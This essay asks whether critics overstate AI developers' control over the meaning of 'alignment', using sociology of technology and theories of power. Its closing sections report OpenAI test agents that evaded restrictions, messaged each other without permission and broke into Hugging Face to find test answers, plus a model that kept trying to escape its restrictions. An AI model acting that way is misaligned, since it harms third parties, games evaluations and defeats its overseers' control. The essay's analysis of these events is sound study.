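# Do power-focused critics overstate AI developers' control over the meaning of alignment?

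## What alignment has meant and how meanings settle

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system act as it should. Almost anyone in the field can accept that definition, because it leaves open what "should" refers to. It could be the intentions of the person using the system, the rules its developer wrote, the user's welfare, the values of a society, or the ability of people to keep the system under control. These often, but not always, require the same behavior.

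A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some critics argue that these companies decide what alignment means for everyone else because they own the models, the money and the platforms. Whether the critics are right depends partly on facts about the companies. It also depends on how a technology that people understand differently comes to have one accepted meaning, which sociologists have studied for more than forty years.

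### Five meanings of alignment

In the sense closest to ordinary engineering, a system is aligned if it does what its user intends. This is difficult because a user's words may not fully convey their purpose. Someone who asks for a shorter essay, for example, does not want the conclusion deleted. This definition does not require that purpose to be good.

Developers of commercial models cannot remain neutral in that way for long. Their products serve millions of strangers, some of whom intend harm, so they write rules, and a model is then aligned if it follows them. Alignment in this sense has no content until somebody writes the rules. A model that followed permissive rules and one that followed strict rules would both be perfectly aligned, even though they would behave differently.

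Serving the user's welfare means doing what is good for the person, which may differ from what they ask for. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user for hours follows his intention but may still harm him. But someone has to define what is good for him, and a doctor, an economist and the man himself would probably each define it differently.

Aligning a model with society's values means considering everyone outside the conversation, including people a user might injure and groups the model might treat unfairly, as well as the law. This raises the hard questions of which society's values to reflect and how to combine the values of people who disagree.

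Staying under human control is a different aim, because it concerns the relation between people and the system more than the content of its answers. A system is aligned in this sense if people can inspect it, correct it and switch it off, and if it does not deceive them or work around them. This meaning reflects a worry about future systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Bad people may still control such a system, but those who use "alignment" this way often treat that as a problem for politics.

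A meaning has no effect on a model until training puts it there. After its initial training, a language model only continues text in plausible ways. Developers make an assistant of it with further training, and the best-known method uses human feedback. Paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and they adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices by the formula

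P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Finally, the engineers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The meaning of alignment here depends on what raters consider "better". Training will produce a cautious chatbot if raters are instructed to reward caution, or one that agrees with people if raters enjoy agreement.

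Those instructions increasingly come from a behaviour specification, a developer's written account of how its model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples. A developer can use the specification to write guidance for raters or sample conversations, or have another model grade answers against it. The model's behaviour can still depart from the specification, because any document leaves cases undecided, raters interpret it differently, and training has unplanned side effects.

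### One request, five verdicts

Suppose a woman has taken an antidepressant for a year and feels well. She tells a chatbot that she will stop tonight, without seeing her doctor, and asks it to say that she is making the right decision.

If alignment means following her intention, the chatbot should probably give her the endorsement, since she is an adult and asked for it plainly. A broader interpretation of her intention would favour a warning, because she presumably wants to stay well and a warning would serve that wish better. But the further an interpretation goes beyond her request, the closer it comes to a judgement about her welfare, and the more of the decision it leaves to the interpreter.

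If alignment means following the developer's rules, the right response depends on what those rules are. A company whose specification bars its model from recommending changes to prescribed treatment would want the chatbot to decline and send her to her doctor. A company that sells a digital companion might instruct its model to support the user's choices, so its chatbot would endorse the plan. Both chatbots would count as aligned. Many people will find that absurd, which suggests that they hold one of the other meanings.

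Her welfare depends on facts the chatbot doesn't yet have. Stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the illness may return. The drug may also be doing her no good. So the chatbot should ask which drug she takes and why she wants to stop now, warn her against stopping overnight, and suggest that she plan a gradual reduction with the person who prescribed it. It might support her wish to come off the drug without endorsing her stopping tonight. Refusing to discuss the matter could be almost as bad for her as praising her plan, since she may go ahead anyway and know less.

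Society's values lead to a similar answer for different reasons. In many countries, law and medical ethics give a competent adult the right to refuse treatment and expect anyone who offers medical advice to take care. The chatbot should therefore explain the risks, avoid posing as a clinician and leave the decision to her. This answer differs from the one based on her welfare if she understands the risks and still wants to stop. A chatbot that serves her welfare then has reason to keep objecting, while one that respects her right to refuse should let the matter rest. A society that gives doctors or families more authority over patients would set different limits on that right.

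If alignment means human control, it hardly settles how the chatbot should answer the request. Either the cautious answer or the endorsement is acceptable, provided that the developer's staff can see what the chatbot told her and can change it. The chatbot would fail by this standard if it gave the cautious answer in tests and the endorsement everywhere else, or if it kept endorsing after its developer had tried to train it to stop.

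The change in the chatbot's behaviour in this example also reveals little about which meaning of alignment the developer adopted. If the developer retrains the chatbot and the endorsements stop, the new answer fits the woman's welfare, society's values and a strict rulebook equally well. It would even fit her intention, on the deeper reading. To tell which meaning the developer adopted, an observer has to examine the developer's stated reasons and the cases where the meanings conflict.

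### How the meaning of a technology settles

The standard sociological account of such conflicts began with the bicycle, in Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), which applied a method from the study of scientific controversies to machines. Sociologists of science had resolved to explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way, without assuming that the accepted ones prevailed because they were true. Under the same rule for technology, as Brey explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, analysts cannot explain an artefact's success by its actual properties. They cannot say that it won because it was better, since people were arguing about what "better" meant. The rule is useful for alignment too, because it keeps analysts from deciding at the outset that one of the five meanings is correct and the others are confusion or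 marketing.

The account starts with relevant social groups, each a set of people who share one understanding of a technology. A group can be a company, an army or scattered individuals who never meet, and its members need not buy or use the technology. Pinch and Bijker's groups for the bicycle include anti-cyclists, who jeered at riders, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. They also treat women cyclists as a separate group, because custom kept women off the high-wheeled bicycle of the day and gave them different problems with it. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* (Prell, 2009) describes a way to find the groups, in which a researcher interviews a few people with an obvious stake, asks them who else matters, and continues until no new names come up.

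Interpretive flexibility is the condition in which different groups understand the same technology or term in different ways. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology, women saw the high-wheeler, a bicycle whose rider sat above an enormous front wheel, as a machine that caught their skirts and threw them off, while the athletic young men who rode it saw it as a way to impress a lady. Pinch and Bijker claim that these two understandings led to different machines. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so once riders were pedalling as fast as they could, only a larger wheel could make them go faster. Makers who saw a sporting machine built larger wheels, up to the 56-inch wheel of the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, while makers who saw a dangerous machine lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back.

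The air tyre is their best example. Dunlop and other promoters offered it as a cure for the vibration of the new low-wheeled bicycles, so to those riders it meant comfort. Much of the public thought it hideous, and messenger boys laughed at the "sausage tyre". Most engineers considered it a monstrosity, and some feared it would make bicycles slip sideways on muddy roads. Sporting cyclists were indifferent because vibration didn't trouble them on their high-wheelers. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at it until it outpaced every rival, and soon all serious racers used air tyres.

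Closure is the point at which one understanding prevails and the others are no longer seriously considered. Pinch and Bijker describe how the air tyre reached closure on the racetrack for both the sporting cyclists and the public. Both groups accepted it as a way to go as fast as possible, which the racers already cared about, without being persuaded that it was a good answer to vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. They add that it was not logically necessary, since one could have replied that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle, or that a track is a poor test of speed on ordinary roads. They explain separately how the engineers came to accept the tyre. A group may therefore adopt a technology for reasons of its own.

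Closure can also come by persuasion, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. It happens when the groups concerned see a problem as solved, though the problem itself may remain. Their bicycle example is an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" on a model called the Facile, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were hazards. They present this only as an attempt at closure. Persuasion did work in a physics dispute. In 1967 Robert Dicke claimed to have measured a slight flattening of the Sun, a result that threatened Einstein's theory of gravity. Henry Hill later published a measurement that contradicted him. The dispute ended because physicists treated Hill's result as settling it, citing it whenever the question came up without exploring the loopholes in his experiment.

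Meanings take time to settle. The invention of the safety bicycle, the low-wheeled ancestor of modern bicycles, is usually dated to 1884, but Pinch and Bijker describe a process that ran from 1879 to 1898. Prell lists three patterns: the groups reach agreement without any of them in charge, one group dominates and imposes its definition, or several go on competing. The critics of AI developers are in effect claiming that alignment follows the pattern of domination. Other scholars object that this account of how meanings settle neglects power, and its defenders concede that users occasionally reopen a meaning that had seemed settled.

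Bijker later added a concept that helps explain why groups find it so hard to see each other's point. A technological frame consists of the shared goals, problems, methods and standards through which a group understands a technology. It includes criteria for telling primary problems from secondary ones, according to *Logic and Epistemological Issues*, in the same Companion. In his chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Bijker illustrates the concept with the American dispute over fluorescent lighting around 1939. The new lamps gave more light for less current. Lamp makers welcomed this as efficiency, but it alarmed the electric utilities, which saw it as lost sales of electricity. According to a Westinghouse letter from that year that Bijker cites, a utility received 80 cents of every dollar a customer spent on the old incandescent lighting but only 44 cents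 with fluorescent, while the lamp suppliers' share rose from 4 cents to 24. The two sides compromised on a third design, a high-intensity lamp.

People who are deeply immersed in a frame will think in its terms, while those who are less immersed, or who use two frames at once, have more freedom. In the medication case, an engineer who trains chatbots may see an error rate to reduce before the next release, and a psychiatrist may see a patient at risk tonight. A psychiatrist employed by the developer might see both.

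### When the technology is a word

Pinch and Bijker wrote about objects, but words appear throughout their account. In 1879, "safety bicycle" could have referred to many different odd machines. By 1898, it meant a low-wheeled bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres, and nobody had to explain that.

Steel offers a closer parallel, because people fought over the word itself. In the mid-nineteenth century Henry Bessemer's process began to produce a metal that did not fit the old categories. Thomas Misa describes, in the same 1992 volume, how makers, chemists and engineers disagreed over whether to call it iron or steel. The label mattered financially because steel fetched a higher price. A definition by carbon content would have let trained chemists decide what counted as steel, whereas steelmakers used the word for any metal that had melted completely during production.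 According to Bijker and Law, steel lost its price premium and the makers' usage won. Misa credits the result "less to written authority than to the daily practice of thousands of steelmen".

The steel case only partly supports the suspicion that producers control meanings. The people who made the metal prevailed over the people who measured it, but no owner decreed the result. Two rival American groups held the patents that the most advanced plants needed, and in 1866 they pooled them and split the licence income 70 to 30. Their agreement determined who could build a modern steelworks, but ordinary usage across the whole trade settled the meaning of "steel".

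A disagreement over a word can last for decades without becoming urgent, because different groups can use the word in different senses, whereas a bicycle's makers have to choose one size of front wheel. Races also showed everyone which bicycle was faster, including people who doubted that speed was what mattered. Alignment has no such neutral test. A count of broken rules tests alignment with rules, and a follow-up of users' health tests alignment with welfare, so a good score won't persuade someone who holds another meaning. To win such people over, a group has to get them to care about the problem that its own test measures, which is closure by redefinition again. Rival groups also have a reason to fight for the word "aligned" instead of picking another, because it is a label worth having, as "steel" was when steel was expensive.

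Alignment is also an awkward mixture, because the word is applied to an artefact that has to take one form. The chatbot must give the woman some answer tonight, and its developer's training largely determines which one. Its behaviour can therefore settle while the word stays in dispute, and people can agree on a definition that no existing model satisfies. This makes evidence about the behaviour weak evidence about the word, and vice versa. As with the safety bicycle, the sign of closure for the word would be that people could say "aligned" without needing to add with what or with whom.

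## The argument that developers control the meaning

Pinch and Bijker explained which groups came to accept the air tyre and why, but they said little about whether some groups had more influence than others. Klein and Kleinman's (2002) main criticism, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, is that the social-construction account treats groups as equals who all take part in shaping a design. It can show that one group's understanding won but not why, because it leaves out what each group was able to do.

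One of their examples is the fluorescent lamp that lamp makers and utilities agreed on as a compromise. A rival high-efficiency design would have let households buy less electricity, but nobody told the public about it. A sociologist who looks for the relevant groups by asking participants who else matters might miss those households, because they had not organised and took no part.

Klein and Kleinman explain such absences by structure, the formal and informal rules that give some people more resources and opportunities than others before a dispute begins. Some rules determine who can take part in the design. Structure also includes dependency, where one organisation controls something another needs. The lamp makers gave way to the utilities because they couldn't promote lighting without the utilities' help. Where an industry is concentrated, its few firms can coordinate, while scattered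 customers can often do little except refuse to buy.

They also distinguish four kinds of resource. The first two are money and political influence. Cultural resources are widely shared assumptions that a group can appeal to, such as the Victorian ideas of propriety that shaped bicycles for women. Technological legacies are existing products whose popularity or unpopularity a group can associate with a new one.

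These concepts fit AI companies well. A developer chooses who attends the meetings where its staff write a behaviour specification. Academics who want to study how it trained a model need its cooperation, and most of its users have no contact with one another. But structure does not always favour the producer. Klein and Kleinman cite a study of American weapons procurement, where the rules let so many groups make demands that project managers kept adding features and the design never settled. Whether a company's money lets it decide the outcome therefore depends on the rules it operates under.

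### Four premises

Applied to AI, this criticism leads to the structural-power reading, the view that unequal resources let frontier developers settle what alignment means. The critics discussed below each supply parts of the case, which can be set out as follows:

1. Developers write the rules that their models follow.
2. They decide which behaviours count as failures of alignment.
3. Researchers, journalists and officials take the meaning of alignment from them.
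4. When someone challenges that meaning, they absorb the challenge.

Therefore, developers control what alignment means.

### Writing the rules and listing the failures

There is good evidence that developers write the rules. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation for six model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions, including which objectives each model was meant to serve and who had chosen them. In half of the cases, he could not find who had chosen the objectives. He concludes that the development team most likely chose them in every case, on behalf of its employer, and he found no role for independent organisations or public institutions. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the company itself chose that source. Chalkidis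 calls the result "corporate alignment".

The paid raters had some discretion, but early projects screened candidates partly on whether they agreed with the development team's own ratings, and the few projects that reported how many raters they used had 30 to 40. Half of this evidence is inferred from what the documentation doesn't mention, which weakens it. The documentation also can't show whether a regulator, a large customer or bad press influenced what the staff wrote.

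In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment" works much like what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, since hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values. An empty signifier is a word, such as "freedom", that people can all endorse because nobody has fixed what it refers to. Laclau thought this emptiness served power, since a group that defines the word by its own aims can present those aims as everyone's.

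A company can leave the word vague in its publicity, but it can't train a model on a vague word. It has to tell raters what to judge. Kirk and colleagues divide this into two decisions. The company can ask for one broad judgement, such as which answer is better, or it can name specific traits. It can then define its terms in detailed guidelines, or leave the raters to interpret them. The two decisions give four combinations:

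| | Raters make one broad judgement | Raters judge named traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines fix the meaning** | OpenAI asked which summary was best and explained in detail what makes a summary good. | Google asked about traits such as safety in its LaMDA chatbot and based its definition of safety on its own AI Principles. |
| **Raters supply the meaning** | LMSYS, which runs a public site for comparing chatbots, asked only which answer was better. | Anthropic asked about helpfulness and harmlessness and mostly let raters decide what those words meant. |

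Kirk and colleagues' map of existing work has 14 entries, 12 of them from companies: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, three from Google and its laboratory DeepMind, and one from the Chinese company Baidu. The other two are datasets from Stanford and LMSYS. The entries were picked as illustrations, so the count doesn't measure the whole field, but it suggests that someone looking for examples in 2023 would have found them mostly at companies.

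Anthropic's place in the table complicates the claim that developers write the rules, because the company chose the words and left other people to interpret them. Kirk and colleagues are wary of this arrangement because the interpreters are often a small and unrepresentative group, such as a few crowdworkers in the United States, and because a company's influence is harder to see when it has written no definition. By naming the traits, the company also limits what raters can judge. A rater asked about harmlessness can decide what is harmful in the answer before her, but she can't make the company ask how a year of such answers affects a user.

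Developers who write the rules also decide what counts as a failure, because a behaviour that no one asks raters about will not lower a model's score. Chalkidis gives a possible example, citing studies that associate heavy use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, and another in which doctors performed worse after continuous exposure to AI systems. Anyone who takes alignment to mean serving the user's welfare could reasonably call these effects misalignment. Yet Chalkidis found that the developers' accounts of harmlessness did not cover them, even as those accounts expanded to include help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

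Outsiders who want to add to the list also have less information than they once did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. According to United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for some of their largest models. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40.

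Even when developers keep their training methods secret, outsiders can observe how their models behave. Anyone with an account can tell a chatbot that she plans to stop her antidepressant tonight, then publish the reply. Developers are best placed to decide what counts as a failure when the behaviour appears only in their own tests, and they have much less of an advantage when millions of people can see it.

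### Taking the meaning from developers

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed defining an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that they chose these criteria because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. Chalkidis found that all six model families, including Alibaba's, followed the criteria in some form, and he describes Askell's group as an "undeclared authority" for the whole industry.

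*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), an academic paper that applies the economic theory of delegation to chatbots, also takes its working definition of an aligned model from Askell's paper. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for such borrowing in 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and in 91% they did not say whose values they had in mind. Smart and colleagues also noticed that researchers often fell back on Anthropic's scheme, either as a guiding principle or by using the company's data. Three of the six people who wrote the paper work at Google Research or Google DeepMind.

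This is the best evidence that researchers take the meaning from developers, but the sampling method weakens it. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, all from company laboratories, and then collected papers that cited them, so they were bound to find a lot of the companies' vocabulary. The study's readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modest after allowing for chance agreement.

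Researchers may also use a company's scheme for reasons other than agreeing with it. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic was the only developer in his survey to publish the human ratings behind one of its models. A doctoral student who needs such ratings and can't afford her own may use Anthropic's without believing that "helpful, honest and harmless" is what alignment means. Klein and Kleinman would call this dependency. It gives Anthropic real influence over what the student measures, but she can still mean something else by "alignment".

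There is less evidence about officials. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim. Their source is earlier work by Kris Shrishak, one of their co-authors. Even if this account is right, one parliament's purchase is weak evidence of what officials in general understand by alignment. Neither Smart and colleagues nor Chalkidis studied news coverage, so they offer no evidence about journalists.

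### Absorbing the challenge

Absorption means adopting a critic's words or demands while keeping the power to decide what those words or demands require. The critics' clearest example is an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for an Anthropic model. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, report that the company used only one principle from the public vote in its later models, although it acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own.

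Peter and Devlin draw on two other critiques to explain why such exercises change so little. Young and colleagues argue that public participation gives large companies some political legitimacy while the models remain under central control. Varshney similarly argues that users may be able to adjust a chatbot's values, but only within limits the company has set. Some critics go further and call alignment itself a decoy.

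The constitution is a weaker example than it first appears, because Anthropic did not have to follow the vote. How a company treats advice it can ignore is a poor guide to how it responds to demands from a court, a legislature or many angry customers. To show that developers absorb challenges, the critics need cases in which refusal would have harmed the company.

### Why unequal resources matter

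Peter and Devlin also offer a theory of why the arrangement would last. They start from the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that powerful institutions produce knowledge that makes their position seem normal, which in turn strengthens the institutions. Usually only organisations that are already wealthy or influential can train a powerful language model. The model learns from online text, which contains many conflicting views, and alignment lets the developer choose which of those views the model repeats and which it suppresses. The model repeats the chosen views to a very large audience, and as people get used to them, the developer's outlook comes to seem like common sense.

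Training on human feedback also tends to narrow the range of a model's answers and shift them toward the preferences of the people who gave the feedback. Peter and Devlin conclude that models harm groups that did not give feedback because of whom the models are aligned with, so better alignment with the same people would not help.

Their starting point, that few organisations can afford to do this, is easy to support. Stanford HAI reports that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models. The computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold over three years. A university laboratory that doubled its computing power every year would have increased it only eightfold in that time.

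The funding gap is also very large. Quartz, summarising the same Stanford report, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. Smart and colleagues mention a public fund, the £15 million Alignment Project within the British government's AI Security Institute. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the American total includes everything from data centres to office software and the British fund pays only for alignment research. Still, a public fund of that size could not pay for a rival to the companies' models.

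These figures measure who can build models, which, as with the steel patents, is different from settling what a word means. Peter and Devlin's theory suggests a possible link, because a chatbot, unlike a steel rail, talks to people and can spread its maker's vocabulary. But they offer it as a theory and do not measure whether people who use these models come to share the developers' idea of alignment.

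### Control or advantage

The four premises could support a strong or a moderate conclusion. The strong conclusion is that developers control the meaning, so no understanding of alignment can prevail while they reject it. The moderate conclusion is that developers have an advantage, so their understanding prevails more often than it would among equals, and challengers have to work harder for each success. One clear case in which outsiders changed the meaning against the developers' wishes would refute the strong conclusion. The moderate conclusion could still hold after many such cases, provided that they were rare or took a lot of effort.

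Klein and Kleinman make the moderate version of this argument about technology in general, writing that structures give some actors "advantages over others". They also imagine an extreme case in which a monopolist sells to small, unorganised firms and can dictate what its product means. Frontier developers do not fit that description, because several of them compete and their customers include governments and large corporations.

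LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also takes a moderate position. He treats alignment as a negotiation among parties with different interests and unequal power, so a model can be aligned for its developer but misaligned for the people it affects. His main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. It learns from arrest records, which reflect past police presence more closely than crime, so it keeps sending officers back to the same districts. Residents of those districts have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected communities can contest such decisions, which would make little sense if developers had complete control.

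Smart and colleagues say they want to intervene before the field's habits harden, so they evidently believe that other meanings are still possible. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state openly which traits they chose and how they defined them, but take no position on who should decide. Chalkidis is harsher, but he criticizes how companies choose objectives for their own products.

Peter and Devlin come closest to the strong version of this argument. They say that companies decide what is "harmful" or "helpful", and that inclusion run by those in power "cannot" dislodge that power. They also report Varshney's view that companies keep ultimate control over the values their models spread. Even so, Peter and Devlin describe alignment as a possible site of resistance. They propose that democratic institutions build their own systems for advising voters, and that communities adapt models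 to represent themselves in video games. Their claim about inclusion also covers only participation that the powerful organise, which leaves open what courts or legislatures could achieve from outside.

These stronger claims are all about the values that models express and the knowledge they pass on. None of these critics argues that developers have settled what the word "alignment" means for everyone who uses it. Kirk and colleagues, Smart and colleagues, and Peter and Devlin all complain that the word has no agreed meaning. That is hard to reconcile with anyone having settled it, unless the vagueness itself suits the companies.

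The charge of overstatement therefore doesn't apply to most of the named critics if it concerns control over the word "alignment". It applies better to Peter and Devlin's statement that companies decide what is harmful. That statement is about the list of failures, and it would be false in any case where a regulator, a court or the public made a developer add a failure it would have left off.

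## What would count as control

If a dozen research groups use Anthropic's definition of an aligned assistant, Anthropic may have power over them, or they may think the definition is good. Their papers would look much the same in either case. The difference would appear only if Anthropic changed its definition and the groups had to choose whether to adopt the new one.

In *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, Brey (2007) adapts a definition from Brian Fay, under which A controls B's behaviour when A deliberately does something that leads B to act as B otherwise would not have. Brey distinguishes control, which determines what someone does, from influence, which only makes the desired behaviour more likely, but he treats the difference as one of degree.

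Developers control the meaning of "alignment" if other people, even those with reasons to object, would adopt a new meaning developers gave it, and if nobody could establish a new meaning against developers' wishes. The relevant people are those whose use of the word affects decisions, such as researchers, journalists, officials, judges and users.

Suppose a proposed meaning of alignment has a 95% chance of prevailing if developers back it and a 5% chance if they oppose it. Developers then have control, or something close to it. If the chances are 50% and 30%, they have influence rather than control, but the moderate version of the critics' argument requires only influence.

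### Three forms of power

The political theorist Steven Lukes described three forms of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The most visible is winning decisions, where people openly disagree and the powerful person prevails (*Lukes on power*, 2010). In alignment, a company would exercise this power if a regulator asked it to stop its chatbot from endorsing sudden changes to medication, and the company refused and got its way. Observers can count such wins as long as the dispute is public.

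Power can also mean setting the agenda so that some questions never come up for decision. A small example came in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates excluded warning signs from May and June. OpenAI discussed these signs in its own report, but the public had mainly the company's account of those months.

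Both of these forms assume that the two sides want different things, as a textbook from SLCC Pressbooks points out. Lukes added a form in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that no conflict arises. He suggested that this might be "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013). For example, people who have only used agreeable chatbots might come to expect agreement from a good assistant and never ask for anything else. Peter and Devlin's theory that developers' outlook becomes common sense describes this kind of power.

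Shaping what users want is also the hardest form of control to test, because satisfied users look the same whether a company met their wishes or created them. A researcher could ask people who had used a flattering chatbot for months what they expect from an assistant, and compare their answers with those of similar people who hadn't used one.

Lukes defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests. Brey rejects that condition, since a teacher can exercise power over a pupil for the pupil's own good. A definition of control over the meaning of alignment should omit it too. A developer could control that meaning and choose an excellent one, and critics could still object that nobody else had a say. Keeping the condition would also require deciding which meaning serves people best, which is in dispute.

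### Four levels of change

To test for control, an observer needs to know what outsiders might succeed in changing. The most obvious candidate is a model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI began developing training to teach its models to stay within their original task and permissions, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A company can also change its written rules, as OpenAI did in February 2025 when it revised the Model Spec to put more weight on customisation and intellectual freedom. Or it can change what it counts as a failure. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced the term "agent spam" for models that post on other people's websites, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports.

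Finally, the right to decide can pass to someone else. After the attack, the Texas congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Under such a law, companies would no longer decide whether to test. A company's good intentions do not transfer the right to decide. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape", but that sentence gives nobody the right to overrule the company.

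These levels can change separately. For example, OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026 and warned that its models did not yet fully reflect it. The levels also differ as evidence about meaning. A change in behaviour is the weakest evidence because one new answer can fit several meanings, as in the antidepressant example. Adding a failure to the list is stronger evidence because it makes something count as misalignment that did not count before. A change in who decides may matter most in the long run because it affects every later decision.

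### Testing for a forced shift

A forced shift is a change at any of these levels that the developer would not have made, or would have made at a different time, without outside pressure. This is Fay's definition, with the company as the party being controlled.

The main test is therefore whether the change would have happened anyway. Early drafts can help answer that, as can the conduct of rival companies that faced no such pressure. A company's own explanation often doesn't settle it. For example, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the February revision to both external feedback and the company's own research, without saying how much each contributed.

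It also matters who wrote the new wording. OpenAI says it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which everyone else directs its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A company that must prohibit "harmful flattery" but can define the term itself has given up less control than one that must accept a regulator's definition. The first company may only have incorporated the criticism into its own rules.

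Another test is whether the change lasted after the pressure eased. If a developer drops a rule once reporters lose interest, the rule was mainly meant to satisfy them. The last test is whether the developer gave up anything, such as sales or time, to make the change. If it gave up little, the change is weak evidence of pressure, because a company might make it for the publicity. Even a large sacrifice doesn't prove pressure, since companies also spend money for their own reasons.

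Those reasons offer three rival explanations for any shift that appears forced. One is commercial interest. A company that sells agents to businesses doesn't want those agents to break into other firms' computers, and it would train them not to even if it had no critics. Admitting a failure can also be good for business. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, argued in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from OpenAI to its model and makes the product sound impressive.

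The company may also have already planned the change and announced it at a convenient moment. Or its staff may have watched a model do something dangerous and concluded that they had to train it differently. Outsiders will often struggle to tell this last explanation from a response to criticism, because the same event can alarm both the engineers and the critics.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents got around the restrictions, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity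 on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

People immediately disagreed about what kind of failure the Hugging Face incident was. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement under the heading "Security". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had never abandoned the goal OpenAI gave them. He was contrasting the incident with a worse case, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* objected to people downplaying the incident by saying that the AI did what it was told. It argued that misalignment was always going to look like that.

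OpenAI later took a similar view. Its August report treated the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood" the incident primarily as a security issue. Outsiders had made the argument first, so it could look as if they forced a change in what counts as a failure.

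The attack probably wasn't a new kind of failure for OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* records that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, publicly described the attack as misalignment as soon as the company disclosed it. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed alignment problems with an internal model that kept trying to escape its restrictions. OpenAI therefore already counted this behaviour as a failure, and changed only how it classified one event. "Agent spam" is a better candidate for a new failure, but OpenAI chose that name itself.

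OpenAI's later emphasis on staying within authorised scope is harder to explain. In August the company said that it had "accelerated our existing work" on alignment training. A company accused of carelessness has an obvious reason to say such things, and OpenAI disclosed the earlier problems on the same day that it linked its agents to the attack. But some of the emphasis clearly predates the critics. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had already taken the earlier model offline for months and trained it to retain its instructions better.

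The event seems to have shaped the details of the new training. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. It then expanded training that rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely. It also began building exercises in which agents come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers, as they had in July. Critics could hardly have asked for this training before they knew the investigation's findings.

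But evidence from the systems had not been enough by itself. CyberScoop reports that an OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May and a monitoring tool flagged activity on 27 June, but the company let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. By late July the agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it, so it is difficult to separate the effect of what OpenAI learned from the effect of its embarrassment.

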